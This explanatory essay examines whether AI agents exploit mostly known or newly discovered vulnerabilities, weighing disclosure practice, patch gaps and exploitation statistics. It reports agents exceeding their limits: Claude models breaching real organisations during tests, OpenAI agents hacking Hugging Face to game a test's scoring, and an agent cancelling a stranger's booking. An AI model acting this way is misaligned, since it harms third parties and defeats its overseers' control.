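# Do autonomous AI agents threaten computer systems mostly through known, unpatched vulnerabilities?

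## Known and unknown vulnerabilities, and what "mostly" could mean

An autonomous AI agent is an AI model that uses tools to plan and carry out many steps, with little or no human direction between steps. Such agents can now break into computer systems. In November 2025 the AI company Anthropic announced that it had stopped what it called the first documented large-scale cyberattack run predominantly by AI, as Smith (2025) reported in *Fortune*. In 2026 agents also got into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests.

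Many break-ins rely on a vulnerability, a flaw in software or hardware that lets someone do what the system should forbid. Some vulnerabilities are public and have a fix, and they stay dangerous only because many machines never received it. Others are known only to whoever found them. Which kind agents mostly use matters because the remedies differ. Faster patching closes public flaws but can't close a secret one until someone writes a patch for it. However, the distinction between known and unknown is less clear than it sounds, and "mostly" can refer to several different counts.

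### The life of one vulnerability

Quayside, a product invented for this example, is a file-sharing server that hospitals and law firms run to receive documents from outsiders. In March 2021 a programmer rewrites the part that checks incoming files and overlooks one case. Every new copy of Quayside has the flaw, and nobody notices for almost five years.

In December 2025 a criminal group notices the flaw and quietly starts stealing files. The flaw is now a zero-day, a vulnerability that attackers exploit, or could exploit, before its vendor has a fix.

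A month later, a security researcher finds the same flaw. She writes a proof of concept, which is code that crashes the server to show that the flaw is real and that she can trigger it. The criminals have an exploit, which is code or a procedure that uses the flaw, in this case to take the files. The difference between the two can be large. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott et al., 2026) tested Anthropic's models on flaws that the Firefox browser had already fixed. A proof of concept passed if it crashed the unpatched version but not the patched one, while an exploit had to read a secret from a file that the software's protections should have kept out of reach.

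The researcher reports the flaw to the vendor on 20 January. Convention determines how long she then keeps it private. Project Zero, Google's vulnerability research team, gives vendors 90 days to produce a fix, plus 30 days for users to install it if the vendor meets the deadline (Willis, 2025). Quayside's vendor needs eight weeks. On 17 March it releases a patched version with a public notice, and the flaw gets a numbered entry in CVE, the public catalogue of disclosed vulnerabilities. Vendors usually fix a flaw before announcing it. *Discovery of Timeline and Crowd Reaction of Software Vulnerability Disclosures* (2024) found this order in 78% of cases, with the vendor's announcement coming about 17 days after the fix on average.

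From 17 March the flaw is an n-day, a vulnerability that is public and has a patch but can still be exploited on systems where the patch hasn't been installed. One hospital installs the patch within three days. A law firm puts it off until July. A second law firm forgets, and in November somebody breaks in using the flaw the vendor fixed in March. The patch gap is the time between a fix becoming visible to outsiders and its installation on a given system, and at the second law firm it has lasted eight months by the time of the break-in.

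In its disclosure guide, CERT/CC, a coordination centre for vulnerability reports at Carnegie Mellon University, distinguishes between a vulnerable product and a vulnerable instance of that product. The vendor repairs the product once, and then somebody has to repair every server that runs it.

Publishing the fix also helps attackers, who can compare the old version with the new one to see what changed. As Xiao and colleagues write, "the patch itself provides a roadmap to the bug". *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) cites 2006 work by Arora and colleagues, which found that disclosures and patches both made attacks more frequent in the short run. *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* (Bonhomme and Dulaunoy, 2026) summarises a 2012 study by Bilge and Dumitraş that used data from 11 million computers. The study identified 18 vulnerabilities that attackers had exploited before disclosure,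 for 312 days on average. After disclosure, the volume of attacks increased by a factor of up to 100,000.

Real vulnerabilities seldom have a timeline as complete as Quayside's. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy, who work at Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, gathered open records on 3,758 vulnerabilities with evidence of exploitation. They could date the disclosure for 98% of them and a patch for only 16%, and they found no dates for the reports to vendors. They also discovered that 40% of the exploitation dates in their first run were actually dates when someone had published exploit code. Publication is a poor stand-in for an attack because, as *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* points out, many flaws with public exploit code are never used in an attack, and many attacks use unpublished code.

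### Between known and unknown

Experts don't agree on what a zero-day is. Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues (2026), in *Look What You Made Us Patch*, count a vulnerability as one if somebody maliciously exploited it before a patch was public. They write for Google's Threat Intelligence Group, whose yearly tally is among the main sources on the subject. The research organisation RAND counts any vulnerability without a public patch, exploited or not. Greig (2026), in *Google*, a news report on a later study by the same Google group, describes zero-days as flaws that attackers exploit before the vendor knows of them. Suppose someone first used the Quayside flaw in February, after the researcher's report and before the patch. It would be a zero-day under Google's and RAND's definitions, but not under Greig's. CERT/CC's *Improving Definitions of Common Terms* lists three meanings each for "zero-day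 vulnerability", "zero-day exploit" and "zero-day attack", and warns that two people can agree something is a zero-day without realising they mean different things.

Flaws in open-source software are harder to classify because developers often write the fix in public. If Quayside were open source, the repaired code might appear in its public repository on 3 March, two weeks before anyone could install a release containing it. Until then, the flaw is strictly neither a zero-day (the vendor has a fix) nor an n-day (nobody has announced anything). But an attacker who reads the code changes can use the fix to find the flaw, so the patch gap has already begun. For the Firefox flaws that Xiao and colleagues studied, the median wait between public fix and release was 19 days, and Mozilla, Firefox's developer, is quick by industry standards.

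The argument over Dirty Frag, a pair of flaws in the Linux operating system, shows how unclear the line between known and unknown vulnerabilities can be. According to Help Net Security's *Dirty Frag* (2026), the researcher Hyunwoo Kim reported both flaws privately at the end of April 2026 and sent patches to the mailing list for Linux networking code. On 7 May he gave the details to a members-only security list. The same day a third party published an exploit for one of the flaws, and Kim then disclosed everything. Help Net Security called this a leak during the embargo, the agreed period of silence. But *Re: Copy Fail 2 / Dirty Frag* (James, 2026) quotes the person who wrote one exploit then in circulation as saying he had built an n-day, an exploit for a publicly known flaw, from the public fix. The second flaw still had no patch in the kernel when the news came out.

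Agents sometimes need less than a published fix to find a flaw. *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026) relays the account of a software developer whose own agents, given only a rough idea of a flaw, found it well before the public patch. This is one person's report, but it suggests that agents could shorten the time during which a flaw is partly known but still safe from attack.

Hardware adds a further delay. A chip maker may fix its driver, the software that runs the chip, long before phone makers pass the fix on. Even a diligent phone owner can do nothing about this delay, which Willis calls the "upstream patch gap".

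Some devices will never get a patch. CERT/CC calls their flaws "forever days" and gives three causes: the vendor has retired the product, the vendor no longer exists, or the owner has decided never to install the fix. The last is more common in safety-critical and industrial equipment. CISA, FBI and NCSC's *Reducing the Attack Surface for End-of-Support Edge Devices* (2026) warns that state-backed attackers use retired routers, firewalls and VPN gateways to get into networks. (CISA is the US cyber defence agency and the NCSC is its British counterpart.) A flaw that becomes public after support for such a device ends may be widely known for years without a fix, which makes it known and unpatched but not an n-day. The agencies advise replacing the device, since the owner has no patch to install.

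Zero-days also become n-days once a patch is released, and they still threaten machines that haven't installed it. Charrier and colleagues counted 90 zero-days that attackers exploited in 2025, and all 90 had patches by the time they wrote in March 2026.

### What an agent adds to a scanner

Automated attacks are decades old. Worms, programs that copy themselves from machine to machine, have spread through known vulnerabilities without any AI, and attackers also have tools that try hundreds of ready-made exploits against every address they can reach. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) describes the limits of such tools. They run the checks and exploits their programmers gave them. When a server responds unexpectedly, they generally can't work out what the response means, change plan, or combine two small weaknesses into one route in, all of which an AI agent can attempt.

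An AI agent can also learn about vulnerabilities by reading published advisories. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) summarises a test in which researchers released an AI-driven worm on an isolated network of 33 machines fifteen times, for seven days each time. On average, it gained elevated access on 23 machines and copied itself to 20. It used advisories to exploit three vulnerabilities that had become public only after the model's training ended. The researchers had made the network vulnerable on purpose, so the success rate is a poor guide to how the worm would perform against a well-run company, but the method carries over. The worm wrote its own attack code for flaws that were already known, so a new exploit is not evidence of a new vulnerability.

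Agents end up inside other people's systems for two different reasons. One is that an attacker sends them, as in the campaign that Anthropic made public in November 2025. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes further attempts to misuse its Claude models, from December 2025 to August 2026.

In the other kind, the agent breaks in without being asked to, while pursuing some other task. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models gained unauthorised access to three real organisations during tests. Anthropic later explained that the model's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left it online. According to Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, agents at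 OpenAI hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, over several days and coordinated on an unsanctioned message board. Greenblatt (2026) wrote in a summary that the agents had been looking for ways to trick the scoring of the test they were taking.

This difference affects which vulnerabilities get used. A criminal who wants money can skip a well-patched server and try the next, so the agents he directs will tend to break into the easy targets. An agent whose task depends on one particular server can't switch to another. If that server is fully patched, the agent must give up, find a way in that needs no vulnerability, or look for a new flaw.

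### Ways in that need no vulnerability

CERT/CC's guide notes that a security incident may involve no vulnerability at all. For example, an intruder with a stolen password can simply log in. Intruders can also exploit misconfigurations, such as a database left open to the internet or a router still using its factory password. CERT/CC defines a vulnerability broadly enough to include configuration errors, but the narrower definition, a flaw in the software or hardware itself, excludes them. The operator can usually correct such errors immediately, and often nobody announces them, so they tend not to appear in vulnerability catalogues.

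The third route is deception, mostly phishing, in which a message tricks someone into handing over a password or running a harmful file. The security company Rapid7 (2026) found that attackers were using AI mainly to speed up established methods such as phishing, and it found no entirely new categories of exploitation.

Whether agents get in "mostly through known vulnerabilities" depends on whether these routes are counted. If 60 of 100 break-ins by agents began with a password or a trick, 30 with an n-day and 10 with a zero-day, known vulnerabilities would account for three quarters of the break-ins that used a vulnerability, but less than a third of all break-ins. Real intrusions are harder to classify, since one may begin with a stolen password and then use an n-day to gain administrator privileges.

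### What "mostly" can count

As a hypothetical example that leaves out attacks using passwords or trickery, suppose agents exploit nine vulnerabilities in one year. One is a zero-day in a popular product. It hits 900 organisations, which each lose some files and $20,000. The other eight are n-days with 30 victims each, mostly small hospitals and factories that had to shut down, and each victim loses $200,000. Suppose also that without agents, ordinary criminals using ordinary scripts would still have hit 200 of the 240 n-day victims, but nobody would have found the zero-day.

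| Count | Zero-day | N-days | Share from known vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct vulnerabilities | 1 | 8 | 89% |
| Victims | 900 | 240 | 21% |
| Total damage | $18 million | $48 million | 73% |
| Damage that AI adds | $18 million | $8 million | 31% |

The answer reverses from each row to the next. The numbers were chosen to produce this, but none is far-fetched. Catalogues count distinct vulnerabilities because those have identifying numbers and dates. An insurer would care about damage, and a government that wants to know what AI changes would care about the last row.

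That row is also the hardest to fill in, because it requires guessing what would have happened without agents. If a human team would have found the same zero-day in the same month and hit the same victims, the $18 million doesn't count, and agents add only the $8 million, all of it through known vulnerabilities.

Timing can also distort the victim count. Suppose the zero-day's vendor released a patch early in the year, and 700 of the 900 victims were compromised after that. Yearly statistics would still count the flaw as a zero-day, but 940 of the 1,140 victims, or 82%, would have been compromised through a vulnerability that already had a patch. Bilge and Dumitraş measured a surge in attacks after disclosure, which suggests that this is a realistic concern.

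A case from early 2026 is hard to classify. An AI research agent from the company Hacktron AI autonomously found a serious flaw in remote-access software from the vendor BeyondTrust. Greig reports that Google's analysts saw one group of attackers exploiting the flaw within four days of its disclosure, and five more groups within seven. The attacks Google describes came after disclosure, so they count as attacks through a known vulnerability. But the flaw was known because an AI had found it, so how much of the damage to attribute to AI depends on how long the flaw would otherwise have gone unnoticed.

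## Three answers and the arguments for each

All sides agree that agents can exploit both public and secret flaws, but they disagree about which should worry defenders more. They give roughly three answers. Some expect agents to do most of their damage through known vulnerabilities, which are plentiful and easy to exploit. Others think the vulnerabilities that agents discover are worse, because no patch exists for them yet. And some think the question is badly posed, because agents can work from so little information that the distinction between known and unknown vulnerabilities matters little, and because intruders often need no vulnerability at all.

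The same organization can support more than one of these answers. Anthropic warned about new vulnerabilities in April 2026 and about old ones in June, and Google's analysts have supplied arguments for all three answers.

### The case that known vulnerabilities dominate

Someone looking for a new vulnerability in a large program has to search the whole program without knowing whether there is anything to find. A security patch removes both difficulties. The attacker knows that the old version had a flaw, and comparing it with the new version, which researchers call patch diffing, narrows the search to the parts that changed. The attacker then works backwards from those changes to the original mistake. This is harder when a product's source code is secret, but still possible, because attackers can compare the compiled programs instead.

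Xiao and colleagues, who say that n-days already cause a large fraction of real-world harm, build their case on this. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. Every patch points to the flaw it fixes.
2. Turning that pointer into a working exploit used to take scarce specialists several weeks.
3. Vendors and IT departments came to rely on that delay when they set their patching schedules.
4. AI models have now removed most of the delay, for about $2,000 per working Windows exploit in the team's tests.

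If all four are true, an organisation that patches on the old schedule is in danger for most of the patch gap, rather than only towards the end as before.

Xiao and colleagues cite well-known cases to show how long attackers used to take to exploit a flaw after its patch came out. WannaCry, the ransomware worm of 2017, struck 59 days after Microsoft released the relevant patch. The public exploit for Citrix Bleed, a 2023 flaw in networking equipment, took about two weeks. Of 25 n-days that the security company Mandiant examined in 2020, 16 took attackers a month or more to exploit. A competent IT department could patch within most of those times. Many of WannaCry's victims hadn't patched after nearly two months, so slow patching was a serious problem before AI sped up attacks.

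Google's Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG) reached a similar view in September 2026 from evidence about attackers' behaviour. Greig reports that the group attributed the year's rise in exploitation to attackers quickly weaponising high-risk flaws "rather than a flood of new zero-days". GTIG suggested that attackers may find it easier or more efficient to have AI tools read patches, disclosure notices and proof-of-concept code than to have them look for new flaws. Its evidence shows which flaws attackers exploited and how quickly, but not why they chose them.

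The remaining premise is that attackers can find enough neglected machines. Raj Samani, chief scientist at Rapid7 (2026), says that many of the incidents his company investigates still begin with "known, unaddressed exposure", and that in those cases "attackers don't need sophistication, they need opportunity". A ransomware gang makes the same money whether it breaks in with a sophisticated technique or a five-month-old vulnerability, so it has no reason to pay for sophistication. However, "exposure" covers more than vulnerabilities. It also includes valid accounts with weak or missing multi-factor authentication (the second check after a password), which were the most common way in that Rapid7 found. Samani's remark therefore supports the claim that attackers exploit whatever defenders have neglected, but it doesn't show how often that was a missing patch.

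The economic argument also has a weakness, because it requires new vulnerabilities to stay noticeably more expensive to exploit than old ones. A hint about where a flaw lies can't make the search harder, so n-days should always be somewhat cheaper to exploit, but the discount could become too small to matter. Xiao and colleagues note that an attacker still has to find targets, deliver the exploit and avoid detection. Those tasks cost much the same whether the flaw is old or new. So as exploit development gets cheaper, the choice between an old flaw and a new one has less effect on the total cost of an attack.

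### The case that discovery is the greater danger

A hospital that installed every patch within an hour of release would have almost nothing to fear from n-days. It would still be exposed to flaws its vendors hadn't heard of. It could limit the damage from those flaws by separating its networks or watching for odd behaviour, but it couldn't fix them, however diligent it was.

That has always been true of zero-days, but they remained a limited problem partly because so few people could find them. The argument that this has changed is mostly about labour. Anthropic made it on 7 April 2026, when it announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it didn't plan to make the model generally available. Logan Graham, who leads the company's team for testing dangerous capabilities, described the model as "extremely autonomous", with the skills of an advanced security researcher, in Axios' *Anthropic holds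 Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026). Instead of releasing the model publicly, Anthropic gave access to a few dozen organisations that build or maintain critical software, so that they could look for their own flaws first.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), which announced the programme of that name, gives the reasoning. Many flaws go unnoticed for years because finding and exploiting them takes "expertise held by only a few skilled security experts". AI models have sharply cut the cost, effort and skill required. Other developers will soon have similar models, and some may be less careful about who uses them, so defenders need a head start.

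Among the thousands of serious flaws that Mythos Preview had found by then, Anthropic highlighted one that had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for unusually good security, for 27 years. Another had been in FFmpeg, a widely used video tool, for 16 years, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. If a model can find flaws that decades of expert review and millions of tests missed, the lack of successful attacks on a piece of software so far is weak evidence that it will stay secure.

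In June 2026, Anthropic predicted in *Expanding Project Glasswing* that many other AI developers would have models of this class within 6 to 12 months, and that attacks could then come much more often and in "much more unpredictable forms". By October it was offering its most capable models, including the later Mythos 5.1, to security professionals who passed its checks. But Anthropic had always worried about the combination of finding flaws and exploiting them, and a model that writes exploits well is also dangerous with n-days. Its decision to hold back Mythos Preview was therefore not a judgment that new vulnerabilities are worse than old ones.

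*Vulnerability Research Is Cooked* (Ptacek, 2026), written by a veteran of the field and published a week before the Mythos announcement, gives a fuller version of the labour argument. Ptacek argues that we were protected partly by good engineering and partly by "a scarcity of elite attention". Top researchers would spend months learning how browsers draw fonts because that could help them break into a valuable, prestigious target. Hardly any of them studied printers or hospital routers. Ptacek thinks agents will remove this protection. The models have already absorbed the documented types of flaw and a great deal about how large programs fit together. An agent can also test whether its exploits work, and it doesn't get bored. Attackers with such labour won't need to choose their targets carefully. "They'll just aim at everything", he writes, including devices that nobody can patch without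 driving out to them and pressing a button.

Ptacek put his forecast to other vulnerability researchers. None disputed its direction, but two had reservations. A friend at a large vendor thought that layered defences, such as sandboxes that confine a program, would keep exploits difficult even once flaws became easy to find. Another, whom Ptacek calls the smartest vulnerability researcher he knows, accepted that agents would produce working zero-days in practically everything, but expected them to be variations on published themes, since much of the best technique has never been written down. The first objection now looks weaker. In tests by Xiao and colleagues in June, Mythos Preview got past several of Windows' built-in protections to take full control of a machine. The second may well hold, but it offers little reassurance, because Ptacek says the most consequential flaws he found in 15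 years of paid work tended to be the boring ones.

Catalogues of known vulnerabilities leave out a great deal of software. The security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) relayed a story about Andrew, who was fourth on the waiting list for a gym class and asked his AI agent whether it could move him to the top. The agent discovered that the booking system let anyone cancel anyone else's reservation, cancelled that of the first person on the list, and reported that Andrew was now third. No vendor had announced this flaw. Schneier concluded that if there is any vulnerability in anything, AIs will find and exploit it. One anecdote can't support so broad a claim, but it illustrates how an agent could find a new vulnerability without being asked to look for one.

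The last premise is that the records miss many zero-days. Charrier and colleagues can count a zero-day only after somebody has detected it and made it public. John Hultquist, chief analyst at GTIG, said that for each zero-day analysts can connect to AI, "there are probably many more out there" (quoted in Axios, *AI-assisted hacking is already here, Google warns*).

The case behind his remark involved criminal groups that GTIG found preparing to exploit an unknown flaw that let them get around two-factor authentication in a popular open-source system. GTIG's analysts inferred AI's involvement from the attackers' code, which had overly helpful comments, a made-up severity rating and a style typical of AI-written scripts. If the criminals had deleted the comments, the analysts would have had much less evidence that AI was involved. Google's announcement was a little more cautious than the news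 coverage. Google called this the first zero-day exploit that it believes an attacker developed with AI, and said that finding it early may have prevented a wide-scale attack. AI can help write an exploit without having found the flaw, but Axios reports signs that the model had also spotted the underlying mistake in this case.

Hultquist gave no number for "many more", and AI-written exploits for old flaws can be missed too, because nothing marks them as AI-written and many victims never learn how an intruder got in. Zero-days are probably undercounted more badly, because defenders don't know what to look for. The long head starts that Bilge and Dumitraş measured are consistent with this. But the difference in undercounting would have to be very large to turn a minority of cases into a majority, and nobody has measured it.

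### The case that the division misleads

In August 2026 Anil Madhavapeddy, a professor of computer science at Cambridge, wrote about how security flaws are handled in OCaml, a programming language whose compiler he helps maintain. Willison (2026), a software developer who blogs about AI, describes the post. Public discussion of a fix normally takes a few days, and Madhavapeddy considers a release within a week or two reasonable. But within about ten minutes of one patch being posted for discussion, his website was receiving probes for that type of flaw. He took this as a sign that automated systems were monitoring public code repositories.

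Madhavapeddy then set his own coding agents looking for the flaw, telling them only roughly what it was about. Claude Fable, an Anthropic model, refused the task. He switched to DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, and found the flaw. Schneier quotes him as saying he "could have been exploiting it well before the public patch was available". He concluded that the rumour of a security problem is now enough for an attacker.

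The probes came after the fix was visible, so they fit the familiar pattern in which attackers use a patch to find the flaw, only much faster. They show that somebody was watching, but not that anyone got in or that an AI model was behind them. The experiment is more novel because it needed no patch. However, Willison and Schneier mention no comparison run in which the same agents searched without the hint. If the agents would have found the flaw anyway, the rumour contributed nothing, and the episode is an example of agents discovering new vulnerabilities. If they wouldn't have, a few careless words gave them much of the guidance that a patch used to provide. We can't judge from one flaw in one project how often this works.

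If Madhavapeddy is right, embargoes will be hard to maintain in their current form. They have always leaked a little, because people have to talk to each other to fix things. Somebody asks a colleague for a review, or mentions that a security problem in one component will delay a release. An outsider used to need days or weeks of skilled work to make use of such a remark. If an agent can do that work in an hour, embargoes have to become either much tighter, which keeps out people who could help with the fix, or much shorter. Willison concludes that this speed looks incompatible with how open-source projects run embargoes now, and that they need new processes. Schneier repeated that conclusion to his own readers.

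One of those readers summarised Madhavapeddy's proposals in a comment. Projects could develop fixes in private and release software continuously. They could also use "virtual patching", in which the companies that carry a website's traffic block an attack before the software has a fix. Madhavapeddy also complained that maintainers of small projects lack the frontier models they need to keep up, and asked for access through Project Glasswing. His own experiment illustrates the problem, because Claude Fable's safeguards stopped him, a maintainer, from testing his own community's software. He still got his answer from another model.

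Dirty Frag, the pair of Linux flaws whose embargo collapsed in May 2026, had already prompted a similar argument. In *AI is Breaking Two Vulnerability Cultures*, Kaufman (2026) thinks AI is undermining two traditions of handling flaws. One is coordinated disclosure, a private report with a deadline, as in the Quayside example. The other, common among Linux developers, is to fix the flaw quickly in public without mentioning that it matters for security, and hope that nobody notices the fix among all the other changes.

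Hoping that nobody notices a security fix works less well when a model can cheaply read every change. Kaufman showed one of the Linux fixes to three leading models, and all of them identified it as a security patch. When he gave them only the changed code, without the surrounding description, one rated it certain to be a security patch, one likely and one unlikely. He warns that he ran each model only once and had no control group. Long embargoes have a different problem, since other people are now searching the same code with the same tools. Nine hours after Hyunwoo Kim reported one of the Linux flaws, another researcher, Kuan-Ting Chen, reported it independently. Kaufman favours very short embargoes that get shorter over time, and he hopes that AI will let defenders work fast enough to make them useful.

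Even a flaw with a published fix may not be properly "known". Nick Craig-Wood, who maintains the file-copying tool rclone, wrote on Hacker News that his project received about 20 security reports in its first ten years and more than 40 in the past month. That is over 200 times the old monthly rate, and he says about three quarters of the reports contain something worth looking at. The wait for a CVE number has grown from two or three days to three or four weeks, so he publishes fixes before the number arrives. Attackers can read such a fix immediately, but a company that decides what to patch by checking CVE numbers may not see it for a month.

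The line between known and unknown vulnerabilities was blurry before AI agents arrived. Google's review of 2022, *The ups and downs of 0-days*, described n-days (known vulnerabilities) that "functioned as 0-days" for attackers. This can happen when phone makers are slow to pass on a fix, a delay called the upstream patch gap. The review also found that 17 of the 41 zero-days exploited that year were variants of previously reported vulnerabilities, so although they counted as new, anyone who had studied the old reports had a good idea where to look.

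A different objection is that the question leaves out most of the ways intruders get in. According to Rapid7, valid accounts with missing or lax multi-factor authentication accounted for 43.9% of the incidents it investigated in 2025. *Manufacturing.net*'s summary of *Google's Cloud Threat Horizons Report* says that identity compromise, such as stolen login tokens, underpinned 83% of incidents. The percentages aren't comparable, because the first covers how intruders initially got in and the second covers what played a part in incidents on cloud systems. Neither is specifically about AI agents. But an agent can use a stolen password as easily as a person can, and patching doesn't prevent that.

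The distinction is still useful to someone who runs a server, because whether there is a patch to install determines what they can do next. The blurring matters most to the people who write fixes and decide when to announce them.

### Where the views part

People who disagree on the question still agree on some practical advice. The team behind Mythos Preview, which drew much attention to new vulnerabilities, told defenders to shorten their patch cycles and turn on automatic updates where they could, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s new AI model finds and exploits zero-days across every major OS*. The disagreements are mostly about facts, and six of them could change the answer.

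- What attackers exploit. GTIG sees mainly the fast reuse of disclosed flaws in 2026, while Hultquist suspects that many AI-made zero-days never reach the records. Good records could confirm the former without ruling out the latter.

- How slowly people patch. The case for known vulnerabilities depends on this at least as much as on AI. If most organisations patched within hours, attackers would get little from reading patches and would have to look for something new.

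- What agents find easier. A patch helps, but by how much? If an exploit for an old flaw costs $2,000 and one for a new flaw costs $3,000, a criminal will hardly care which he uses. If the new one costs $200,000, he'll care a great deal.

- Whether discovery feeds the known stock. A flaw that a defender finds and fixes becomes an n-day on every machine that misses the patch. Anthropic itself said in June, not for the first time, that the bottleneck was now verifying, disclosing and patching flaws. Jacob Aron had already drawn the gloomy inference in May, in a post reproduced by Risky Bulletin: "If the bottleneck is patching then we're becoming less secure". Google takes a longer view. deSouza (2026), in *Defending Your Enterprise When AI Models Can Find Vulnerabilities Faster Than Ever*, expects code to end up harder to exploit than ever, after a "critical window of risk" on the way there.

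- Whether targets stay predictable. Nobody can patch everything at once, so defenders try to guess which flaws attackers will use. Christiaan Beek of Rapid7 says that "predictive lead time is a thing of the past", and Xiao and colleagues think Microsoft's ratings of how likely exploitation is are calibrated to human researchers. If attackers do aim at everything, as Ptacek expects, then guessing well will save defenders much less work.

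- Where the worst damage lies. Anthropic estimates that a major attack on most of its Glasswing partners could affect more than 100 million people each, which is the kind of disaster people have in mind when they worry about zero-days. Xiao and colleagues worry about medical devices and industrial control systems that are slow or difficult to patch, and WannaCry did its damage through a flaw that Microsoft had already fixed. Known vulnerabilities could easily account for most break-ins and still not for the worst one.

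## What the records of exploited vulnerabilities show

Two respected sources on past attacks appear to contradict each other about how soon attackers exploit vulnerabilities. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), from Mandiant, a Google company that investigates break-ins, estimates that the mean time-to-exploit in 2025 was minus seven days. Time-to-exploit is the interval from a patch or disclosure to the first known exploitation, so the estimate means that, on average, exploitation began a week before the patch or disclosure. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) covers the 495 entries that the company added in the first half of 2026 to its KEV list, a catalogue of vulnerabilities with evidence of exploitation. Attackers had exploited 23.4% of them on or before the day the CVE entry came out, down from 28.9% in 2025.

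Zero-days look normal in Mandiant's figure but like a shrinking minority in VulnCheck's. Both figures can be right, because the two companies calculate different statistics about different sets of flaws. Neither company separates AI agents from other attackers. Kutscher doesn't consider 2025 the year when breaches became the direct result of AI, so the M-Trends figures mostly describe what attackers did without agents.

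### How an average goes negative

Suppose attackers exploit ten flaws in a year, three of them 60 days before the patch and seven 20 days after it. The total is minus 180 plus 140 days, or minus 40, so the mean is minus 4 days, while the median is plus 20. A headline that attackers now strike four days before the patch would be arithmetically correct but would describe none of the ten flaws. A company that installed every patch within two weeks of its release would have fixed seven of the ten before they were exploited.

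Adding an eleventh flaw, an old one that attackers first exploit 900 days after its patch, raises the mean from minus 4 to 78 days but leaves the median at 20. So a mean depends heavily on a few extreme cases at either end, and on whether it includes old flaws.

Kutscher takes the average of minus seven days as evidence that exploitation is "routinely occurring before a patch is even released". That may be true, but an average doesn't show how often it happens. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* gives the earlier averages, 63 days for 2018 and minus 1 for 2024. The average could have fallen from minus 1 to minus 7 because attackers exploited more zero-days, or because they exploited the same number for longer before anyone noticed.

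Zero-days may well be the majority in Mandiant's data. In 2023 they made up 70% of the exploited vulnerabilities it analysed, according to Breaker Rolfe (2024), in *Google Mandiant*. Kutscher doesn't give their share for 2025. The invented example therefore shows how far a negative mean could mislead, but Mandiant's real data may have the opposite mix.

VulnCheck publishes the whole distribution, which is much more useful than an average. Its 495 additions break down like this:

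| First evidence of exploitation, counted from CVE publication | Vulnerabilities | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Within a day, or earlier | 114 | 23.0% |
| CVE entry not yet published | 2 | 0.4% |
| 1 to 31 days | 75 | 15.2% |
| 32 to 365 days | 156 | 31.5% |
| 1 to 2 years | 56 | 11.3% |
| 2 to 4 years | 37 | 7.5% |
| More than 4 years | 55 | 11.1% |

The median time from a flaw's publication to evidence of its exploitation was 80 days, down from 120 in 2025, even though attackers had exploited a smaller share of flaws by publication day. The share first exploited between publication day and day 80 must therefore have grown, from at most 21% of the list to about 27%, as it would if attackers were reusing public flaws faster.

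The 23.4% only approximates the zero-day rate, because VulnCheck counts from the CVE entry, not from the patch. The maintainer of rclone, for example, now waits three or four weeks for a CVE number and publishes his fixes before it arrives. An attack in those weeks would count as exploitation before publication, even though users could already have patched. Conversely, if an attack goes unnoticed for six months, a zero-day can appear in the list as an n-day.

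### Counting old flaws, or leaving them out

The sources probably disagree mainly because they include flaws of different ages. Two companies measured the time between a flaw's publication and its appearance on CISA's KEV list. Heaton (2026), who writes for a small consultancy, included flaws of every age in *The vulnerability that gets you is eight months old* and found a median of 242 days across 1,732 entries. Rapid7's *2026 Global Threat Landscape Report key takeaways* (2026) covers newly disclosed flaws with a severity score of 7 or more out of 10, and gives a median of 5.0 days for 2025, down from 8.5 the year before.

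Neither median measures the time to exploitation, because CISA publishes the date on which it adds a flaw to its list, and attackers may have started using the flaw days or years earlier. CISA launched the list in November 2021, so a flaw that attackers were already using in 2015 has a gap of nearly six years or more. Such gaps inflate Heaton's median. His title also overstates his result, because he measured how long a flaw had been public when CISA listed it.

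Rapid7's mean is 28.5 days and its median is 5.0, so a few slow cases pull the average up even among new flaws. Rapid7 also reports that the number of severe new flaws with confirmed exploitation rose from 7 in 2022 to 71 in 2024 and 146 in 2025. The 2022 count seems implausibly low, so much of the rise since then probably reflects better detection and record-keeping.

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) also concentrates on new flaws. GTIG counted 141 vulnerabilities that became public and were exploited between January and August 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025. N-days do not make up most of the count, although GTIG denied that new zero-days were driving the rise.

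GTIG's monthly count for 2025 averaged 10.5 exploited flaws, of which 8 were zero-days. For 2026 the averages were 18 and 11, according to *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (Mascellino, 2026). Subtracting the zero-days leaves about 2.5 n-days a month in 2025 and 7 in 2026. N-days therefore more than doubled, but zero-days still made up about three fifths of the 2026 total, down from about three quarters in 2025.

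Whether n-days supplied most of the growth depends on which figures we use. On the rounded averages, they supplied about 4.5 of the extra 7.5 flaws a month. But Google Threat Intelligence Group's (GTIG) own annual review counted 90 zero-days for 2025, or 7.5 a month, and if we use that figure with the exact totals, zero-days and n-days contributed about equally. August also raised the zero-day average. GTIG recorded 22 zero-days that month, which implies only nine or ten a month from January to July. The study's data end in August, so they can't show whether that month was chance or the start of a lasting increase.

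GTIG has stronger evidence about severity. Markovic (2026), in *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want*, reports that exploited flaws in GTIG's High Risk category rose from 28 in 2025 to 75 in the first eight months of 2026. Other exploited flaws stayed at 8.25 a month, with 99 in 2025 and 66 in the first eight months of 2026, so the entire increase in the monthly rate was in the High Risk category. Kelli Vanderlee, a senior analyst at GTIG, told Greig that attackers can usually exploit such flaws reliably and on a wide scale. This is consistent with attackers rushing to use the best of the newly public flaws, although the severity figures don't separate n-days from zero-days.

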